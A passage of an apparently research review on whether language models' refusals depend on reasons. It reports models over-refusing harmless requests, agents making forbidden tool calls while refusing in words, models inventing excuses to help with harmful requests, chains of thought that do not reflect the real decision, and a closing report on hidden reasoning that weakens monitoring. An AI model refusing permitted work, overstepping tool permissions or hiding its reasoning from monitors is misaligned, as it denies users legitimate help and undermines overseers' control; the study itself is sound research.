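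In many cases, the model generated reasons to help and then complied. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested it. Yet when Yong and Bach asked whether the requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, so they could clearly still recognise harmful requests.

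The excuses also changed the models' internal signals. In s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach measured one signal for perceived harm and another for compliance. After an excuse, perceived harm fell by 2.9 and compliance rose by 3.1. When they regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both signals barely moved. Raising perceived harm again after an excuse made the model refuse again.

The model invents a fact that would justify helping and then acts on it, which looks more like reasoning from false premises than like a deleted verdict. But these excuses may not explain most of the change. They appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer. And in s1.1-7B, the compliance signal was already high at the end of the prompt, before the chain of thought began. The training may have made the model inclined to help before it produced any excuse.

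### Training on written policies

Yong and Bach largely prevented the problem by adding 50 examples of reasoning based on written safety policies to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was just as good at mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, the chain of thought still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. It may have weighed the excuse and rejected it, or its refusal may no longer have depended on what it wrote.

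This experiment shows that a few policy examples can protect refusal while a model learns something else, but not how well policy-based refusal would survive later training without them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It used model-spec midtraining, an alignment method based on a written specification of how a model should behave. Harmless follow-up training could erase the behaviour this method had taught while leaving the model's capabilities intact. So behaviour taught from a written specification won't necessarily last.

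Training a model to reason over a policy could make its refusals last longer under fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could train copies of one base model to refuse equally reliably, some on bare refusals and others by reasoning over a policy, using the same amount of training text. They could train another copy in an unrelated habit, such as always giving distances in kilometres, and then measure how much harmless fine-tuning it takes to halve how often each behaviour occurs. If the policy-trained refusals lasted far longer than both the bare refusals and the kilometres habit, quick removal would be evidence that a model had learned only verdicts. If all three disappeared at about the same rate, quick removal would be better evidence about the effects of fine-tuning in general than about refusal.

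## Do refusals change when the reasons for them change?

The devaluation test from the rat experiments is a more direct way to find out whether a refusal depends on reasons, because it changes the reasons for a response without any retraining. Where a refusal is located in the network and how quickly retraining removes it don't show this. Several groups have done something close to the devaluation test with language models, by changing the facts, the form of the answer or the rule.

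Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a Python process?" because a program he wrote has frozen. Killing a process means making the computer stop running it, so a model should answer. Replacing "kill" with "stop" changes the wording but not the meaning. If the user instead adds that the process runs the alarm on a hospital's heart monitors, and that he wants it off without the nurses noticing, there is a good reason to refuse, even though the question is worded the same way.

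| | Same response as before | Different response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording changes ("kill" becomes "stop") | The wording made no difference | The response followed the wording |
| Only the reasons change (the process runs an alarm) | The response ignored the reasons | The response followed the reasons |

A model that bases its decisions on reasons should keep its response when only the wording of a request changes, and change it when the reasons change. Both tests are needed, because a model that answers everything passes the first, and a model that refuses every prompt that mentions a hospital passes the second.

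### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest, a public set of test prompts, includes questions much like the one about the Python process. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures over-refusal as the share of the safe prompts that a model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on this and other test sets in August 2026. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because earlier models often refused them, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%. A separate safety classifier blocked another 17.4%, so most of the refusals a user would see came from the classifier.

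Current models can therefore tell that killing a process is harmless. But XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on similar questions. A model could then have stored a second verdict, that "kill" is fine next to "process", without getting better at judging harm. This explanation fits the results on FalseReject, a newer set, where the same six models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts. But those prompts may just be harder, or less clearly harmless.

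Some models also refuse harmless requests across a whole subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless requests about biological research, although there were only 12, each asked five times. The model seems to be sorting these requests by topic, though a developer might choose to be that cautious where one mistake could be catastrophic.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836). This suggests that the models differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

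### What the answer would be used for

Jordan also changed what requests asked for while keeping their topic. The 265 original requests asked for something usable, such as code or instructions, and the models sometimes refused them. Jordan rewrote each one to ask for an explanation of the same subject and tried each rewrite four times. The models answered 263 of the rewrites all four times. Jordan would have expected about 29 if rewriting made no difference.

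These refusals seem to depend on what an answer would let someone do, not just on its topic. But a request for an explanation is also worded differently from a request for instructions. Jordan has not yet tested paraphrases that still ask for something usable, so the models may have been responding partly to the wording.

Changing who would benefit from a request made no detectable difference to how often Claude Haiku 4.5 refused it. In 88 pairs of requests that differed only in this respect, the model refused 74.8% of those meant to help others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. If refusals depended on weighing harm against benefit, we might expect a larger difference. However, the model may have treated the stated purpose as unreliable, or treated the harm as too serious for the purpose to matter.

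### When the safe choice becomes harmful

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) contains the experiment closest to devaluation. In one of its scenarios, a program is writing a lot of data to a file server when an archiving job is due. The cautious choice is to log this and wait for someone to review it. A monitor then reports that the program has altered more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds, as ransomware does. Waiting is now harmful, so the model should kill the process.

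In their main test, Choi and Kwon gave 12 models a set of 351 safety scenarios, each with four possible actions. They then updated each scenario so that the originally safe action became harmful. Models that had chosen correctly at first kept the same action after the update 32.4% of the time on average, ranging from 16.2% for Qwen3-32B to 77.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. On ordinary commonsense questions with similar updates, the average was 15.1%.

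Some of this gap may arise because the updates for the commonsense questions had to point clearly to a new answer, while those for the safety scenarios could be ethically complex. In a smaller comparison of 73 more closely matched pairs, four models stuck with their first choice 11.9 percentage points more often in the safety scenarios.

Choi and Kwon then asked three of the models what the original action would now lead to. In 271 of the 320 cases where a model had stuck with that action, it correctly predicted the harm. This behavior resembles that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit for food it will no longer eat. The models' written explanations also suggest habit, since in 76% of the failures that the researchers examined, the model rejected a type of action whatever the circumstances.

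Distrust of the update could also explain why a model sticks with its first choice. When the system prompt described the update as unverified, seven models stuck with their first choice 44.4% of the time, up from 25.0%. Describing it as verified reduced the rate only from 25.0% to 22.5%, so doubt about the facts doesn't explain most of the original failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception. It dismissed the update as fabricated or manipulative in 14 of the 21 failures examined. In 24 more scenarios like the one about the file server, where the new facts came from monitors or sensors, models rarely stuck with the harmful action.

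Most of the models therefore changed their choice most of the time, which we would not expect if they were following a simple list of verdicts. But they were choosing between actions, not deciding whether to refuse a user. The updates also made caution dangerous, whereas learning that the neighbour is unconscious behind the locked door makes helping justified. A model might respond to one kind of change and not the other.

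### Harm the model has to infer

A harmful request can also contain no harmful wording if the model must combine several pieces of information to discover its aim. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, either stated outright or left for the model to infer. The final question was neutral in both cases. Some prompts also contained thousands of tokens of unrelated text from books.

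| Unrelated text | Safe responses, aim stated | Safe responses, aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

The researchers counted a response as unsafe only if another model gave it the highest score for fulfilling the harmful aim. This counted partial answers and misunderstandings as safe, so the true refusal rate was probably lower.

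Fu and colleagues tested whether the models missed the aim because the puzzle was too hard. They gave GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, harmless puzzles with the same structure, and it solved at least 95% of those that required inference. On the hardest harmful puzzles, only 40% of its responses were safe. So it could usually combine the information, but it did not reliably refuse when the result was harmful.

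With the longest prompts, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased safe responses from the larger GPT-oss-120b from 12% to 63%. In the smaller model's chains of thought, failures to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% of responses to 13.0%. The models may check a request for harm when they first read it, but check their later conclusions only if they reason for longer. This would fit the earlier finding that inserting an assistant header partway through a harmful answer can restore refusal.

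Fu and colleagues also tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a *distilled model*, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one.

| Version | Safe, aim stated | Safe, aim inferred | Refused harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both versions were safer when they had to infer the aim, but they also refused more than a third of the harmless prompts. Some of the added safety may come from a greater willingness to refuse rather than from better recognition of harm. It can't all come from that, because STAR-1 refused nearly as many harmless prompts as SafePath and was much less safe when the aim was unstated.

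### Refusing in words and acting through tools

An *agent* is a model that can use software tools, for example to search a database or export a file. It uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a command that other software carries out. If a model shouldn't reveal patient records in a message, it usually shouldn't retrieve them for the same user either.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in simulated jobs in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and collected 17,420 results. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call but refused in their final message. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, or in about 5% of the trials with forbidden requests. When the system prompt instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 trials where it refused in words.

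These responses may be less contradictory than they seem, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, after all the tool calls. A model might have retrieved the records, seen what they contained and then refused to share them. But the tool descriptions identified the data as sensitive, so the model already had a reason to refuse before it made the call.

With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of trials, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of trials, and Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of its advantage to avoiding tools. But a model that had decided to refuse would also make no calls, so we can't tell from this figure whether Claude had a well-founded reason to refuse or was generally reluctant to use tools.

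The system prompt also affected how often GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls, which it did in 16% of trials when the prompt encouraged tool use and in 73% when it contained safety instructions. Some of this change is reasonable, because a model should take its operator's instructions into account. However, general encouragement to use tools doesn't give a model permission to open confidential records.

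### Answering in multiple choice

Models also refuse less when they answer multiple-choice questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two formats. Both models refused some of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on the rest, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

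In Llama, the refusal signal was much weaker in the multiple-choice format. For open-ended questions that it usually refused, its activations at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. Llama therefore seems not to have formed much of a refusal, unlike the models with an added persona that computed a refusal but didn't express it. Qwen's results pointed the same way but were weak, and it had refused few questions.

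Most of the effect came from the instruction about answer format rather than the list of options. Adding that instruction reduced Llama's probability of beginning with a typical refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05. The researchers also disabled the *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing an answer letter. This restored only a little of Llama's tendency to refuse, and less or none of Qwen's.

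The change of format is partly substantive, because choosing one of four supplied answers usually reveals less than writing a full explanation. Epifantsev and colleagues also measured only the refusal direction, so Llama may still have represented the hazard, which models can do separately from refusal.

### Changing the rule

Some models read a written policy and judge whether content breaks it, so researchers can easily change only the rule. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models records of AI agents' actions, along with either a strict or a lenient policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should if the models were following the policy.

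The researchers also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. In four of the models, some rewrites changed more verdicts than repeating the identical prompt did, and the largest excess was about 10%. Moving the exceptions to the front was often enough to cause this. The largest model they tested, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess overall.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond about equally strongly to meaningful and meaningless changes, but their figures show a much stronger response to the meaningful ones. A more serious limitation is that they measured which way the verdicts changed, not whether each new verdict was correct. A model that just became more permissive whenever the policy sounded relaxed would score well.

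OpenAI trained two open models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, to reason from a policy supplied at the time of use. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the content correctly under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. Before this training, the original models scored 32.5% and 32.1%.

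This scoring is demanding because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). Training for the task clearly helped, but OpenAI did not report what happens when someone reverses a single rule. OpenAI also warns that the models' chains of thought may contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they received, so a correct label with a plausible explanation isn't enough to show that the model used the rule.

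Developers of other *guard models*, which screen content for safety, have found that these models don't always follow the policy in their prompt. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Gen receives the policy but still uses its own fixed categories. To counter this, *SingGuard* (2026) trains on rules edited to add exemptions or widen their scope, and works out the correct label again for each version. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach, tests it by showing a model the same image under different policies, and reports that its own model usually changes its decision to match.

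### Rules in the prompt and rules learned in training

A model that is good at following instructions may follow a new rule in its prompt without having learned the reasons for its usual rules. To test whether a chat model has learned the reason for a rule, researchers would have to leave the rule out of the prompt and change a fact that the reason depends on. Nobody appears to have done this cleanly for refusals.

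Developers could test this by training a model to refuse questions about using an invented glue indoors, and including documents explaining that its solvent damages the lungs. After training, the model would read in the operator's product database that the manufacturer has replaced the solvent, and that a paint the model has always discussed freely now contains the old one. The database wouldn't mention any policy or refusal. If the model refuses because of the solvent, it should start answering questions about the glue and stop recommending the paint for indoor use. If it has a cached verdict about the glue, neither answer should change. As a control, another copy of the model could read only that the glue has a new colour, which shouldn't affect its refusals.

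### Other explanations for inconsistent refusals

A model might fail these tests because it can't apply its principles. Fu and colleagues' results with more reasoning support this explanation, as does Choi and Kwon's finding that Llama-3.1-8B took account of the update in only 59% of the failures examined. But it is a poor explanation for GPT-5.4, which predicted the harmful consequence correctly about as often when it persisted in its choice (94.2%) as when it changed it (94.0%). Better predictions therefore don't seem to have made it change.

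Conflicting aims could explain why a model follows an instruction about tools or answer format when it would otherwise refuse. But if the model were weighing that instruction against the harm, it should still refuse some of the most dangerous requests. Epifantsev and colleagues found almost no refusals in the multiple-choice format, even for the questions that Llama refused most often in the open-ended format. The instruction may have outweighed every hazard in the set, but it seems more likely that the model did little weighing.

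A developer may deliberately make a model ignore most claims about emergencies because users can lie. In that case, the developer has done the reasoning, and the model may still be applying a cached verdict.

People are inconsistent too. In a 1975 field experiment that Jordan describes, 50.0% of people agreed to a request after turning down a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request. Jordan tried the same sequence on models, asking for their opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved some criticism. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these requests when asked directly and 65.8% after receiving the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

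Most of the refusals Jordan examined were for lack of evidence rather than to prevent harm, so they may not behave like safety refusals. But they show that a response can change when the reasons for it have not. We wouldn't conclude from the 1975 experiment that people have no reasons for what they agree to, and the same inconsistency in a model doesn't rule out reasons either. But people also do many things out of habit, so a model that fails in the same ways as people could still be relying on cached verdicts.

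## When does a reasoning model settle on refusing?

A reasoning model could use its chain of thought to weigh an emergency next door against the risk of burglary, or only to justify a decision it made while reading the request. Two groups have tried to find out which happens, and their results seem to conflict at first.

### Running the same request again

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, plus 500 more borderline ones in the first test. Three of the models are distilled, meaning they learned from a larger model: two from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-8B from a larger Qwen3. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment.

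Each model wrote five chains of thought for each request and then five answers from each chain. GPT-OSS-20B scored all the answers, including its own, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for detailed, convincing help. Answers that follow the same chain should agree more than answers that follow different chains if the chain affects the decision, but not if the model decides before the chain begins.

The team measured disagreement by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far scores typically lie from their average. In their example, a model writes two chains for one request, and every answer scores 0 after one chain and 1 after the other. The pooled scores average 0.5, and each is 0.5 away from that, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Among answers that follow the same chain, it is 0. The choice of chain therefore accounts for all of the disagreement.

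| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, answers from one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought reduced disagreement in all four models, which is evidence that the chain affects the outcome. A model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same every time it processes the same request, so a verdict stored before the chain began can't explain why one chain leads to refusal and another to help. The difference must come from the words sampled in the chain.

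In GPT-OSS-20B, though, this rarely happened. A standard deviation of 0.045 is what we would get if about one request in eleven split evenly between refusal and full help, and the rest had the same outcome every time. But as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a consistent outcome doesn't prove that the model decided early. It might weigh the request afresh in each chain and reach the same conclusion each time.

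### What the first sentence can do

To find out where in the chain the model settles on an outcome, the researchers kept only the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest and an answer ten times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. If the outcomes still vary, the model hasn't settled. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 32 requests each, picked because the choice of chain had clearly determined the outcome.

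In the distilled Llama model, much of the variation disappeared early, often after a single sentence. On a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 reruns when its chain of thought opened by describing someone asking for this, but its answers scored 0.98 on average when the chain opened by treating the question as the model's own. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced similar results when given these openings, which it had not written, with average scores of 0.13 and 1.00 respectively.

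Yamaguchi and colleagues describe such openings as semantically similar, but their examples suggest a consistent difference. Of the openings they give for six requests, nine describe a person asking for something. After each of these nine, the Llama model's average score was between 0.00 and 0.07. After openings in which the model itself had a task to work out, the scores varied widely and were often close to 1. When the opening mentions a person asking, the model may go on to consider whether to help that person, whereas after the other openings it may consider only how to do the task. The first sentence may therefore matter because it sets the question for the rest of the chain, rather than because it contains a verdict.

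Even so, this counts against principled reasoning in the distilled model. Identity theft does the same harm whichever opening sentence the model uses, so a model that based its decision on the harm should reach the same decision after either one. Like the distilled model, some chat models could refuse but needed a cue to do it. They refused partway through a harmful answer only after researchers inserted an assistant header.

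A distilled model learns by imitating its teacher's finished reasoning chains, so it may have learned which openings tend to end in refusal. That would explain why two models with the same teacher react alike. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the openings on the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so they can't say whether it reacts the same way.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually over the chain, which looks more like deliberation. However, this is an average over 32 requests, and it would also fall smoothly if each chain settled abruptly at a different point. The individual chains that the researchers show do change gradually, but they come from only three requests.

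The two models also faced different requests, because the researchers picked requests for each model on which it wavered. The examples for the Llama model include identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic, while those for GPT-OSS-20B include a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B may have taken longer to settle because its requests were more borderline. It is also a larger model, so the contrast can't be attributed to training alone.

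### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that thinking contributes little to whether a model refuses. They also tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and added Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. Each model responded once to each of 2,500 harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals and 6,750 harmless requests, most of which resemble harmful ones. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the activations at the first token of the chain of thought, whether the final answer would be a refusal.

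They report the probe's success mainly as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen request that the model refused higher than a randomly chosen one that it answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose the probe scores three refused requests at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two answered ones at 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

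The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, and from 0.90 to 0.97 when the team pooled the harmful and harmless requests. With a cut-off to turn its scores into yes-or-no predictions, the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. A probe given only the first token's identity did little or no better than guessing, so the information was in the activations. The signal was weak while the model read most of the request and rose sharply towards the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues also found signs of refusal in chat models.

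A high AUROC leaves more room for the chain than it may seem to. Imagine 100 requests, of which a model always refuses 30 and always answers 30. The remaining 40 depend entirely on the chain, and half of them happen to end in refusal. A probe that could read everything the model knew before its chain would score these groups at 1, 0 and 0.5. There are 50 refusals and 50 answers, which makes 2,500 pairs. The probe ranks 2,100 of them correctly and ties on the other 400. Counting each tie as half,

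AUROC = (2,100 + 200) / 2,500 = 0.92

So the probe could reach an AUROC in the observed range even if the chain of thought determined the outcome in 40% of cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues found so little variation in GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes that the true share is probably much smaller, at least for that model, but this can't be established from the probe's accuracy.

### Cutting the chain short

Ri and colleagues also tested the chain more directly. They sampled eight chains for each request, cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from what remained. If a share *q* of those answers are refusals, the disagreement among them is

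4 × q × (1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. The team averaged this over chains and called it *continuation variance*. It was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the thinking in all four models. A chain whose answers agree 95% of the time has a value of 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, so by this measure the outcome was close to fixed. Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the chain mostly completes what the beginning has set up.

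Yamaguchi and colleagues had the model regenerate the rest of its chain of thought, whereas Ri and colleagues describe sampling final answers from a shortened chain. If the model answered without thinking further, low variance shows that its responses at that point were consistent, but not that more thinking would leave them unchanged. For example, a model that always helped when stopped 20% of the way through its chain and always refused after the full chain would have a continuation variance of 0 at both points.

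Another comparison partly fills this gap. The team sampled 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off. Thinking changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful.

However, thinking did not consistently improve the models' judgement. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to help more with harmful and harmless requests alike, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. If the models had used their reasoning to tell the two apart, they should have helped with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, but no model improved consistently on both measures. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

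Thinking may help more when a model has to discover the harm. When Fu and colleagues hid a harmful aim in very long prompts, more reasoning led to more safe responses. Some of that rise could be the same general shift towards refusing. But GPT-OSS-20B also missed the harm less often in its chains of thought, so reasoning seems to have helped it recognise harm that it hadn't recognised when it finished reading the prompt.

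### Changes of mind on the page

Chains of thought often look like deliberation, moving from a request's possible danger to an innocent purpose and back to the danger. To find out whether such turns matter, Ri and colleagues had three other models label each sentence of a chain as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards helping, or neutral. All three gave the same label to 64% of sentences, so the labels are usable but rough. Between 15% and 34% of chains changed stance at least once.

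For each change, the team cut the chain just before and just after it, and sampled 100 final answers from each version. They called a change meaningful if it shifted the refusal rate by a statistically significant amount, and *performative* if it didn't. Between 71% and 92% of changes were performative. About three quarters of all changes came when the outcome was already *locked*, meaning the model was refusing at most 5% or at least 95% of the time.

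Their counts per chain show that the models differed a good deal:

| Model | Changes of stance per chain | Meaningful changes per chain | Share that were meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

Calling a passage "performative" overstates what the test shows. If a model considers that the user might be locked out of his own house, finds this unlikely from the way he writes, and refuses as it would have done anyway, the test would count the passage as performative because the refusal rate hasn't moved, even though the model considered a reason and rejected it. The test would also usually miss a real but modest effect, since 100 answers on each side are too few to reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 50% from one of 60%. Neither point is much reason to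 drop the label for the changes that came when the outcome was locked, since those passages at most confirmed a decision and certainly didn't settle a close one.

The meaningful changes were few, but between 87% and 98% of them moved the outcome in the direction that the text implied. When reasoning in favor of refusal had a detectable effect, it usually made the model more likely to refuse. In these few cases, the model seems to have acted on its written reasons.

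### A refusal signal that drops at the end

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse, and applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose as the model read and thought about a harmful request, then stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer. There it fell abruptly, and the models went on to help. This drop, which they call the *refusal cliff*, is hard to reconcile with an early decision. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

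The cliff occurs at the formatting tokens that close the chain of thought. These tokens are the same in every response, so attention heads must bring in any information about the request from earlier tokens. The team found a small set of heads that lowered the refusal score there. Switching them off brought harmful answers below 10% in the poorly aligned models. Cutting the thinking short also made the cliff smaller and refusals more frequent, so the chain of thought seems to have helped suppress refusal.

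The probe may not measure intention, even though its scores suggest that these models intended to refuse until the last moment. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to ordinary requests, so it could have learned to detect harm as well as refusal. The high score during the thinking might then mean only that the model recognised the harm, which chat models can do while still helping. The score falls before a harmful answer, so it must reflect something besides harm, but we can't infer from this what it reflects in the middle of a chain.

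This reading would also reconcile the cliff with the two other studies. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a cliff, and its outcome also often depended on its first sentence. That sentence could make the model likely to help while its activations still represent the request as harmful. The cliff would then be the point where this score first reflects an outcome that was already likely. The experiment with the attention heads shows that the final tokens are a necessary step toward a harmful answer, but it doesn't show that the outcome was still open until the model reached them.

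### Borderline requests and all the rest

Most of the apparent conflict between Yamaguchi and colleagues and Ri and colleagues comes from their choice of requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined the chain of thought only for requests where they already knew it determined the outcome, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all requests, including those a model always refuses or always answers. If the prompt determines the outcome for most requests and the chain of thought determines it for a minority, a probe on the first token will predict refusal well overall, most changes of stance will have no effect, and a few will strongly affect the outcome.

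The studies also measured different things. A probe shows that information about the outcome is present early, but the chain of thought could still sometimes change that outcome. Rerunning the chain shows that its words can change the outcome, but not how many of those words express reasons. In the distilled Llama model, a turn of phrase was enough to change the outcome.

The findings on GPT-OSS-20B are harder to reconcile. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that its outcome stayed open well into the chain of thought, while Ri and colleagues found it nearly fixed after a fifth of the chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 requests, a small and unusual set, so the outcome could stay open on those without moving Ri and colleagues' average over thousands of requests. GPT-OSS-20B also changed its stance least often of the four models, but its changes were the most likely to matter, which supports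 this explanation and suggests that the model may deliberate rarely but with some effect.

Yet nobody has shown that the two findings come from different requests. Ri and colleagues did not report continuation variance separately for requests on which the model wavers, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not resample chains for requests the model treats consistently. Researchers could test this by cutting GPT-OSS-20B's chains at the 20% mark on requests it sometimes refuses, then comparing the answers it gives immediately with those it gives after finishing the chain. If the immediate answers were consistent but often differed from the later ones, both groups would be right about what they measured, and thinking would matter more than Ri and colleagues conclude.

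### Decided early, but how?

If the prompt does settle most refusals, the model may have looked up a cached verdict, the right response may have been obvious, or the model may have worked through the reasons without writing them down. In all three cases, a probe could predict the outcome from the first token.

Research on other kinds of question suggests that a model can settle on an answer early simply because the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final multiple-choice answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the models' activations partway through the chain of thought. On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost as soon as the chain began, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved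 as the chain went on. The gap between activations and text was smaller on these harder questions, but GPT-OSS-120B's text still lagged somewhat behind its activations.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern in five small chat models. In one task, which is close to moral judgement, the models had to think step by step and then say whether a social interaction was acceptable. A probe on the last token before the chain of thought predicted the answer with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model, and writing out the reasoning hardly changed accuracy. On logic problems, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88, and writing out the reasoning often improved accuracy, raising Gemma 2 9B's from 65.4% to 89.6%.

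An answer that probes can read early can still change. On a task about spotting anachronisms, probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the models began to write, and thinking improved the models' performance little. But when Cox and colleagues replaced a correct chain of thought with a misleading one, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

The researchers also steered the models towards the opposite answer while the models were writing, and the chains of thought sometimes included false claims to support it, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The excuses that Yong and Bach found in models trained on mathematics look similar, which suggests that a model's inclination can shape the reasons it writes. But steering rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, so the inclination may influence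 models trained to reason less.

Ri and colleagues accept that some of their requests may have been clear enough to decide immediately. That can't fully explain the early decisions, because the models were so often wrong. Qwen3-8B helped with 86.9% of the harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. The requests were written to mislead, and the models seem to have treated them as easy when they weren't. This is consistent with either a cached verdict based on what a request looks like or a quick assessment that was wrong because the request was disguised.

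Researchers could separate these possibilities by applying a first-token probe to the request about the neighbour's door, with and without a believable report that he is lying unconscious inside. They would also need a version with an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as the colour of the door. If the emergency changed the probe's prediction and the colour didn't, the early decision would already depend on a reason. If the prediction stayed at "refuse" and the model stopped refusing only after discussing the emergency, the reasoning chain would have changed the decision. A model that refused throughout might have a cached verdict, or it might not have treated the report as true.

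A model can work out a lot before it writes anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report on those tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best result among models tested earlier.

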